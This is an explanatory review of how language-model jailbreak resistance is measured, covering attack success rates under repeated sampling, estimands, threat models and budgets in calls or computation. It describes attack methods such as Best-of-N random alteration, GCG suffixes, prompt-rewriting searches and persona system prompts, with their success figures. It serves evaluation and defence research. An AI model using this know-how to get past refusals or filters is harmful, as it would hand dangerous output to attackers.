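# Measuring how easily language models are jailbroken: success curves, scaling laws and item response theory

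## Why one pass rate does not describe a model's resistance to jailbreaks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write about almost anything, including subjects where a good answer would help someone do serious harm. Developers therefore give them further training, called safety training, that teaches them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request its developer trained it to refuse.

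Safety training changes the model itself. *SoK*, a review of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists four other kinds of defence that developers put around the model: input filters, output filters, standing instructions, and controls that act while the model is writing. Someone attacking a commercial product from outside may face several of these at once.

Most published tests reduce the outcome to one percentage, the attack success rate. This percentage depends on how many times the tester tried each request, so a model that scores 2% is not necessarily safer than one that scores 5%. Two models that both score 2% with one try per request can score 2% and 87% after a hundred.

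### How a test arrives at its percentage

A test begins with a list of K harmful requests. An attack turns each request into an attacked prompt, for example by wrapping it in a persuasive story or scrambling some of its letters. The model responds, and a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. An attempt is one attacked prompt and the model's one response to it.

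Xu and colleagues point out that the judge should compare the response with the original harmful request, because the rewriting can hide what the attacker wanted. Without that comparison, the measured success rate can be badly wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They read 50 of one small model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases had marked the attack successful on all 50 requests.

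The attack success rate (ASR) is usually calculated as the share of harmful requests on which the judge finds a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, remark that the name is misleading because this calculation counts the attacker's goals, not the attacks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, instead divides successes by attempts. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests each and required four of five judge models to agree before counting a success. Pooled over two kinds of attack, the success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. One attack was a search in which a second model kept rewriting the prompt, and the other was a single persuasive message. Each search counted as one attempt, as did each message. For Fable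 5, the search succeeded 5.02% of the time and the message 0.42%, so the pooled 2.72% describes neither attack.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score z, and the software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Higher temperatures make lower-scoring tokens more likely. The model may therefore refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with the same prompt on another.

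Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the verdict on the same request changes between runs. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to four small open models at four temperatures, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests drew mixed verdicts over the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, 23.6% of requests changed verdict between seeds at temperature 1.0. At temperature 0, where verdicts should in principle stay the same, 5.1% still changed, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences on graphics processors and inconsistency in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text had the highest share of unstable verdicts, at 89%, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The overall figure therefore partly reflects doubt about what counts as harmful.

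A single run on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. That is decent accuracy for measuring the model's typical behaviour, but an attacker who can ask again doesn't need the typical answer to be harmful.

### What repetition does to the number

Let p be the per-request success probability, the chance that one attempt on a given harmful request succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If an attacker makes N independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so at least one succeeds with probability

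1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, the probability of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts, an example from Nguyen and colleagues, and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because the inventors of one attack had sampled that many responses per request and counted a request as broken if the best response succeeded. The inventors then compared their result with that of a rival attack that got one response per request. The two scores estimated different quantities, or estimands.

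ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker learns nothing from earlier ones. If the attacker reads each refusal and adapts the next prompt, ASR@N may rise faster with N than the formula predicts.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, an old and small open model. With one response per request, a language-model judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, at the default temperature of the software they used, the same judge found at least one success for half the requests. An informal manual check put the share closer to 42%.

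The single-response test could easily miss this. Suppose all 50 requests had the same probability p of being jailbroken on a single attempt. An ASR@100 of 50%, meaning that half the requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, would put p at about 0.7%. A tester who tried each request once would then have about a 71% chance of seeing no successful jailbreaks. In practice, p varies between requests, and how it varies can matter more than its average.

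In imaginary model A, every harmful request has probability p = 0.02 of succeeding on each attempt. In imaginary model B, 2% of harmful requests succeed every time and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request (N) | ASR@N, model A | ASR@N, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 35 | 51% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 2% |

A and B are the two extremes. The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, so for a given average p, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same p and lowest when each p is either 0 or 1. A model with an ASR@1 of 2% can therefore have an ASR@100 anywhere from 2% to 87%. If one request in ten has p = 0.2 and the rest have p = 0, ASR@1 is again 2%. ASR@10 is about 9%, and the curve then levels off at 10% because the other 90% of requests never succeed.

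It takes a second pass through the test to tell model A from model B. On 1,000 requests, each model shows about 20 successes per pass. In model B, the same 20 requests succeed both times. In model A, on average fewer than one request does.

Chouldechova and colleagues spread successful jailbreaks more evenly across requests just by changing how the model sampled its responses. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from two versions of Llama 2, under each of 49 sampling settings. The average single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the very highest temperatures, but ASR@49, the share of requests for which at least one of 49 tries succeeded, rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but gave a small chance of success to requests that had previously had almost none. These changes had little effect on the average,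 but a small chance on each try was enough to produce successes within 49 tries.

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization with one that appends machine-written suffixes. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes had a lower success rate with one attempt (ASR@1), but they overtook the suffixes by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, their success rate was about 93%, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

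*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Best-of-N attack, which randomly alters a request in this way to make N varied attempts and counts as successful if any one of them works. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plain request sent once succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 varied attempts the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. A successful prompt worked only about one time in five when sent again, so much of the attack's success came from chance, on prompts that usually fail.

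A model's resistance also varies by subject. In Franco's tests, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded for exploit development, ransomware and election interference, while both Fable models resisted almost completely in these areas. Fable 5.1 had a pooled rate of 8.19%, but persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. (Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap between it and the other two models.) Someone worried about ransomware would therefore choose a different model from someone worried about manipulation.

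p also depends on how the attack is configured. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack with three different instruction templates. The best template reached 69% on the open model Mistral-7B, and the three together covered 88%, so a researcher who reports one template measures only part of what the attack can do.

### Two continuous measures

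A success curve treats susceptibility as a matter of degree by plotting attack success rate against the attacker's budget, measured in attempts, computation, money or working hours. Developers can use the curve to see how much more budget an attacker needs to succeed after a new defence, evaluators can compare models at the budget a real attacker would have, and regulators can limit the success rate allowed at a stated budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting such curves because they distinguish a low risk per attempt from lasting resistance.

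The curve can also be read in reverse, to find how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues found that the random-alteration attack needed 484 attempts per request on Llama 3.1 8B before 95% of requests had succeeded at least once. They had estimated 466 from only 200 attempts per request. The budget can also be measured in money. Hughes and colleagues reached a 50% success rate on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request, at a cost of $9.

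The other way is to place models and attacked prompts on one common scale. Item response theory, a family of statistical models best known from educational testing, uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate how hard each prompt is to resist and how resistant each model is. A developer can then find prompts near the limit of what a model can resist, an evaluator can compare models that faced different prompts, and a regulator can set a requirement that a company cannot meet by choosing an easier test. This depends on roughly the same prompts being hard for different models. Franco's three models failed on largely different prompts, which is a reason to check this assumption before trusting the scale.

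### When pass or fail is the right question

A yes-or-no result is enough for some purposes. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, often serves as an "existence proof", where one example shows that a flaw exists. Engineers can start repairing the flaw without knowing p. Pass or fail also works where a single success would be unacceptable, for example because one complete answer would be enough to cause irreversible harm. A pass should still be reported with the number of attempts, since ten million failed attempts justify much more confidence than ten.

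In June 2026 the choice between the two kinds of question had large consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone until July 1.

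In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any developer at present, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general rule, "essentially halt" new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the formula supports part of it. If p is above zero, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty with enough independent attempts, so whether anyone has ever broken a model depends heavily on how hard people have tried. The formula does not settle whether this particular success was tolerable, which depends on what the attacker gained. Anthropic reported that weaker public models could produce the same results.

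Anthropic has since drafted a graded alternative, a severity scale from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower on ease than one that works on the first or second try, so p affects the grade indirectly.

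Anthropic followed the find-and-fix pattern, training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that what gets through in the rest contains too little information to help an attacker. But this single rate doesn't show whether retrying a blocked prompt would work. It eventually would if every attempt had a small chance of success, as in model A, but not if the only prompts that get through are a few fixed phrasings that always do, as in model B.

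## Deciding what quantity the test should estimate

A measured success rate estimates some underlying quantity, and comparing two rates is useful only if they estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of patients on the usual one. The doctors want to know whether future patients would do better on the new treatment, and the two percentages are evidence about that. If the doctors had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other, a bigger trial would not have made the percentages comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found the equivalent mistake in well-known studies of jailbreaking.

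### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states who attacks, with what access and budget, for which goals, and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into three components. The success criteria determine whether a response to a request is the behaviour the tester is looking for. The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests matter and how much weight each carries. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as what the attacker can see, how many attempts they may make and the model's settings.

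In practice, a judge stands in for the success criteria, and a list of K requests stands in for the goal distribution. The tester must also decide how to combine verdicts, for instance whether a request counts as broken when one particular response succeeds or when any of N responses does. Together these choices define the estimand. With one response per request, it is the average success probability p over the goal distribution. With N independent attempts with the same p, it is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N.

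Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that a comparison of the two estimands would support the intended claim, for example that one model is safer. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. If a tester defined harm as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply the definition perfectly, but the rate would have no bearing on safety. Even with a sensible definition, the comparison is misleading if the judge makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's.

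### One response against 392

Their main example is a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The inventors of the Generation Exploitation attack reported a success rate of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for a rival attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. Its inventors tried 49 settings and generated eight responses under each, for the 392 responses per request mentioned earlier. A scoring model selected the most promising of the 392, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. GCG's inventors ran the search for 500 steps and then generated a single response to the final version.

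Let p₁ to p₄₉ be the chances that one response succeeds under each of the 49 settings. If the scoring model always picks a successful response when there is one, Generation Exploitation fails on a request only when all 392 responses fail. Its estimand is therefore the average over requests of

1 − (1 − p₁)^8 × (1 − p₂)^8 × … × (1 − p₄₉)^8.

The estimand for GCG is the average of p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If p were the same for every request and setting, a p of about 0.0056 would be enough to produce the other attack's reported 0.89. That is roughly a fiftieth of GCG's 0.31, so we can't tell from the two published figures which attack is more likely to succeed on a given attempt.

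When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the single-response success rate was about 20%, lower than GCG's 31%. They suggest a fairer comparison that counts GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 search steps succeeds.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on the open model Vicuna reversed when both had the same response limit. At first, an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five responses per request, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

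Papers can use the same name for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that in one paper "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best template, while in another it allows a different attack prompt for each request. The choice of measure can change the result substantially. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple and colleagues tested 36 versions of an attack that encodes the request against Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests and the average version on 16%. For every request, at least one version succeeded. All three results are correct, but the last one assumes the attacker has 36 attempts per request.

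### How sampling settings change ASR@N

The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation concluded that models are more vulnerable under certain sampling settings. The rerun counts against this for Llama 2 13B, where higher temperatures raised ASR@49 but barely changed the single-response rate. On Llama 2 7B, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves contributed to that model's vulnerability.

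ASR@49 can rise while the average stays the same. Suppose a model is given 100 requests at a temperature near zero, where it gives almost the same answer every time. It always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80, so ASR@1 and ASR@49 are both 20%. If raising the temperature lowers p from 1 to 0.8 for the 20 requests and raises it from 0 to 0.05 for the 80, the average is still 20%. But a request with p = 0.05 has a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts, so ASR@49 rises to about 94%.

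The real measurements had this shape. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as a rise in the entropy of p, meaning that its values scatter across the range and no longer pile up at a few points. (In the example, the variance of p actually falls, because the values leave the two extremes.)

### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise a success rate this much, an attack that uses many attempts should have to beat plain repetition. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attacks on eight models. Many of the attacks could revise a prompt up to 50 times per request, but the baseline was one response to each unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B, that baseline succeeded 31% of the time, and the best attack reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues tried plain repetition on requests from that study.

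Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times, with no jailbreak and at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Sixteen of the 17 attacks had scored below 83%.

This result should be discounted somewhat because the two teams used different judges, a temperature of 2.0 is far above common defaults, and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. Nguyen and colleagues' similar test, described earlier, used different requests and an ordinary temperature of 0.8, and reached only 50% after 100 responses.

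Newer models show the same effect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. Between one response at temperature zero and 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama looked safer than Qwen until about 1,000 responses per request. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that is wrong only once in several thousand could produce some of these successes.

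Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the unaltered requests with the same settings and the same number of responses as the attack, alongside the usual single-response baseline. The gap between the attack and the repeated baseline is what the attack adds. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest the Best-of-N attack as an even tougher baseline. The choice of baseline matters most when comparing attacks. For someone asking how safe a model is, an 83% success rate is just as bad whether it comes from plain repetition or a clever attack.

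### Which requests belong in the test

A 31% baseline, with a single response and no attack, is odd for a model with safety training. The baseline ranged from 31% to 52% across the eight models Chu and colleagues tested. They built their list of requests from the usage policies of five companies, with ten for each of 16 categories, and two annotators checked that every request violated the policy for its category. Averaged over the models, the baseline was 6% for hate and harassment and 8% for terrorism, but 86% for "Political Activities" and 94% for "AI Usage Disclosure".

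Chouldechova and colleagues judged many of the requests harmless. One "Adult Content" request, for example, is for tips on using adult dating apps. They then checked all ten political requests against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that compliance would clearly break the policy for one request, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven.

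Many of the ten requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, without naming the candidate or the policies. A model might reasonably say yes and ask for details. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 3 had refused the one clear violation. Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as evidence that models fail to follow their developers' policies. But two of the ten requests are harmless and seven are borderline, so the category can't support that conclusion, even if someone else might sort the borderline ones differently.

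Another warning sign in Chu and colleagues' results is that, on average, the attacks made success less likely in the categories with high baselines. The success rate for political requests fell from 86% without an attack to 67% with one, and the rate for AI-disclosure requests fell from 94% to 64%, while the rate for requests about hate and harassment rose from 6% to 38%. If a model would answer a question without an attack, the attack has no refusal to overcome, and rewriting the question may only make it harder to answer.

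Harmless requests also hide differences between models. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless and every model answers them. If attacks succeed on 10% of the other 70 requests for one model and 20% for another, the measured success rates will be 37% and 44%, so a model that is twice as vulnerable looks only slightly worse.

Even if every request is truly harmful, a test can't show that a model is weaker on one subject than on another unless the requests for both subjects are equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues liken an unequal test to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They would accept comparing the rates if each subject's requests reflected what real users ask about it. The rates would then describe how often the model misbehaves in use, but not whether it is inherently weaker on one subject.

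The tester should also say whether the result is about the list itself or about all requests like those on it. *New Report* (2026), which introduces guidance from the US standards agency NIST, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample of requests might have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly on one list even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar requests in general.

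The value of p also depends on the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful response. For the most successful rewording, the chance was 28%. A test with one wording per goal may therefore miss most of the harmful responses an ordinary user could get by rephrasing.

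### Instructions, settings and filters

Operators usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and might, for example, tell the model to act as an English tutor. Most jailbreak tests use a default system prompt or none. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of system prompt matters. They prepared attack prompts under the default and reused them, unchanged, under other system prompts, five of which gave the model a personality trait, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. They used 50 requests, seven open models and three attacks, and set the temperature to zero to limit random variation.

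The largest increase was on Llama 2 7B, where a system prompt describing a conscientious person raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. The same prompt added 4 points for a second attack on that model and nothing for a third. The largest decrease was on Llama 3.1 8B, where a prompt describing an agreeable person lowered another attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. No trait was consistently safer.

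In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher success rate than the default. That count somewhat overstates the pattern, because it compares the default with the highest of five results and includes rises of a single success in 50 requests. The rise was exactly one success (two points) in three of the 18 combinations and at least ten points in seven.

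Park and colleagues also repeated the test on two other sets of requests, with a simpler judge. The jump on Llama 2 7B disappeared, and the attack scored 0% under every system prompt. A drop on Llama 3.1 8B persisted. An extraverted personality cut the same attack's success on that model from 90% to 38% on the original requests, and from 97% to 69% and 90% to 60% on the other two sets. The exact size of these effects is therefore uncertain, but system prompts clearly can change the result. Ordinary system prompts also change it. Under 15 role prompts that users had shared online, the same attack's success rate on Llama 2 13B ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor, compared with 14% by default.

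That attack scored 88% on Llama 2 7B in Chu and colleagues' study, but Park and colleagues measured 2% on the same model under the default system prompt. The two teams used different requests and judging rules, and possibly differed in other details, so we can't tell from the published figures which difference mattered most. Naming the model and the attack is therefore not enough to define an estimand.

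A test should specify its sampling settings for the same reason. Larsen found that temperature zero gives the most stable answers, which makes it convenient for testing, but it hides most of what an attacker could gain by asking again. Nguyen and colleagues therefore accept it as a control but advise against relying on it alone when the real product samples at random.

The conditions should also include how the attacker prepared. Park and colleagues' prompts came from a search under the default system prompt, so their results apply to an attacker who didn't know the real system prompt or didn't adapt to it. An attacker who could search against the finished product might do better. It also matters whether the attacker developed the prompts on the test requests, since prompts tuned to those requests may work less well on new ones.

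Finally, the tester has to choose between testing the bare model and testing the whole product, including any filters around it. The choice can change which attack looks most dangerous. Chu and colleagues' best attack on bare models belonged to a family that modifies known jailbreak templates. They report that even lightweight defences stopped that family completely, because its prompts resemble one another. A developer deciding whether safety training has worked needs the bare-model result, and so does anyone worried about open models, whose users can leave the filters out. A company about to launch a chatbot needs the result for the full product with its real system prompt.

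### Matching the estimand to the question

ASR@1 and ASR@N are both averages over requests. Users who cannot accept even one successful jailbreak care more about the request most likely to succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines worst-query risk as the largest p among a given number of requests. It distinguishes this from aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of those requests succeeds when the model answers each once.

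Two sets of 1,000 requests can have the same aggregate risk but very different worst-query risks. If each request succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The chance is also 63% if one request has p = 0.63 and the rest have p = 0. The worst-query risk is 0.001 in the first set and 0.63 in the second. A developer could remove the risk in the second set by fixing a single weakness, but not in the first, where the risk is spread evenly across all the requests.

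The worst case also depends on how many requests the model receives, so a worst-case figure is incomplete without that number. If one request in 1,000 has p above 0.5, a random set of 100 requests has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

| What the user wants to know | Estimand | What else the tester must state |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a single attempt succeed? | ASR@1, the average of p | The goal distribution, the attack and the model's settings |
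| What share of harmful requests can a persistent attacker get answered? | ASR@N, the share with at least one success in N attempts | N, and whether the attacker learns from earlier attempts |
| How much does an attacker have to spend? | The smallest budget at which ASR reaches a chosen level | The level and the unit of budget; if the success curve flattens out below that level, no budget is enough |
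| How bad is the weakest point? | The largest p among a given number of requests | The number of requests and the population they come from |
| Which model is more resistant, if the models faced different prompts? | Scale position, θ | Which prompts link the models, and evidence that prompts keep roughly the same order of difficulty from model to model |

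## Choosing a measure of attack strength

The horizontal axis of a success curve needs a unit, and attackers use several resources at once, including attempts, computation and money. One attacker might use a second language model to polish each prompt, which takes computation and money, and send only a few prompts to the model under attack. Another might send hundreds of random variations that take almost no computation or money to write. The first attack looks more efficient if we count attempts, but the second may look more efficient if we count computation.

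### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it captures | Who can observe it | Which attackers it misdescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target model | How often the attacker needs access, and so how exposed they are to rate limits and bans | The tester, the attacker and the company running the model | Those who prepare elsewhere and send one finished prompt |
| Computation | The work done by every model involved in the attack | A tester who runs all the models; for closed models it is an estimate | People who write prompts by hand |
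| Money | What the attack costs at current prices | The attacker and the tester; the company sees only its own charges | People with free or stolen access |
| Length of the attack input | How much material the attacker packs into one prompt | The tester, the attacker and the company | Those who find a short prompt that works |
| Conversation turns | How long the attacker has to steer the model | The tester, the attacker and the company | Those who spread the work over separate conversations |
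| Hours of expert work | The skill and effort needed to discover a jailbreak | Whoever keeps the testers' records | Anyone who copies a jailbreak that someone else found |

In a test without follow-up messages, a call is the same as an attempt. Attempts are easy to count, but some are much more likely to succeed than others. Franco tested three Anthropic models at AI4I, an institute in Turin, and found that nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrite the prompt after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites (AI4I, 2026). Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play had confirmed success rates of at most 0.2% in about 50,000 attempts against each model. An attacker with three attempts and a good rewriting method may therefore be more dangerous than one with thousands of attempts who uses only fixed disguises.

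Input length matters most for many-shot attacks, which fill one long prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate. Longer prompts succeed more often, but Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that the reason is unclear. The extra examples may cause the higher success rate, or models built to accept long inputs may be easier to attack.

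Conversation turns are harder to count as attempts. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that build context over several turns to steer the model towards a harmful answer. A ten-turn conversation calls the model ten times, but the early messages may be harmless preparation, so counting them as failed jailbreaks would be odd. A tester can avoid this by reporting the number of conversations and the maximum number of turns in each. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". Plotting that improvement would require success rates for trajectories of stated lengths.

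Money is the easiest unit for a non-specialist to understand, but prices change. If the price of a call halves, the same attack costs half as much, even though the model is as resistant as before.

### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring attack strength mainly in calls to the target model when the attacker can see only the model's inputs and outputs. Every such attack has to make calls, but only some use a helper model. Companies also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. A tester can count calls to a closed model directly but has to guess how much computation each one takes.

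They re-ran 11 published attacks against five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Each attack could make up to 100 calls per request and stopped at its first success. Refusals and blocked responses counted towards the limit, as did the practice runs that some attacks make before they start. Ten responses returned in one batch counted as ten calls. Attacks that needed a helper model all used the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 4, another language model, judged the responses.

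The table shows the success rates of five of the attacks, averaged over the five models, on 100 requests from a standard list called JailbreakBench. Best-of-N makes random changes to the request. The other four use a helper model to write or rewrite prompts.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
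| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Among the eight attacks that could use all 100 calls, ReNeLLM ranked first throughout. PAIR ranked last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Best-of-N, which uses no helper model, started well behind TAP, matched it at 30 calls and was seven points ahead at 100.

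ReNeLLM's lead depends on which model's calls are counted, because it calls its helper model often. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it needed one call to the target to reach a 60% success rate, but an average of 17 calls to the helper. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and seven to the helper. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed four target calls and 30 helper calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 and 20. These figures somewhat understate ReNeLLM's calls, since they leave out the separate model that checks its rewrites. An attacker worried about being banned would still prefer ReNeLLM, but one paying for a large helper model might not.

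Three of the 11 attacks consist of a few fixed templates. One of these, CodeAttack, averaged 91% on the same requests with at most eight calls per request and no helper model. It seems to take very little effort because the count excludes the researchers' work in writing the templates. He et al. acknowledge this, and also that they didn't count tokens or prices and didn't test conversations with several turns.

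To check whether the curves depended on a few unusual requests, He and colleagues resampled the requests at random 2,000 times for two of the models. The curves kept their general shapes, though some attacks were too close to separate at particular budgets. The resampling doesn't measure how much results vary when an attack is run again. Attackers allowed the same number of calls can also differ in capability. On another list of requests, HarmBench, replacing the helper with a different small model raised the average success rate of one attack, AutoDAN, from 28% to 49%.

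He and colleagues also tried some of the attacks on three newer models, with 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as the judge. Best-of-N succeeded on an average of only 7% of requests, while TAP and ReNeLLM both averaged 35%. Even at the same budget, whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer depended on the attack. TAP succeeded on 12% of requests with Gemini and 43% with Claude, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 54% with Gemini and 21% with Claude.

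### Counting computation on both sides

Attacks that use very different methods can be compared by how much computation they require. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures this in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Some attacks also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would affect the model's output. This adds about twice as much computation as running the model. The paper adds up the computation used by the target, any helper model and the judge, and plots the attack success rate against the total.

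Measuring attack strength in operations shows differences that counting attempts misses. With up to ten steps per request, the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded on 73% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and a set of simple templates succeeded on 94%. GCG took about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while the templates took 23 trillion. A defence that stopped only GCG would leave the model open to the templates, which need less computation.

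Measuring attack strength in computation can mislead when the models differ in size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes roughly 14 times as much computation. Most of the apparent gain in resistance comes from this extra computation per run. An attacker who uses a commercial service doesn't pay for that computation directly.

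More safety training does not always make a model harder to jailbreak. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The template attack succeeded within ten steps on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after further training on comparisons between answers, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The computation needed to reach 50% success fell from 52 to 41 to 26 trillion operations. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training resisted the templates and PAIR better than the original, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

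He and colleagues object to measuring attack strength by computation, because two attacks that use the same amount may make very different numbers of calls, and because outsiders can't measure the computation of closed models. Ehghaghi and colleagues respond to a different worry, that computation is too abstract, by pointing out that anyone who knows the hardware and prices can convert it into energy, time or money. Computation suits an attacker who runs an open model on their own machines, while the number of calls suits someone attacking a commercial service, who is likely to run out of access before computation.

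Howe and colleagues had earlier plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's. They trained classifiers of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters to sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. They then trained the classifiers further on attacked examples, which is called adversarial training. For each amount of adversarial training, they estimated how much computation an attacker needed to make the classifier wrong on 2% of the examples it had previously got right.

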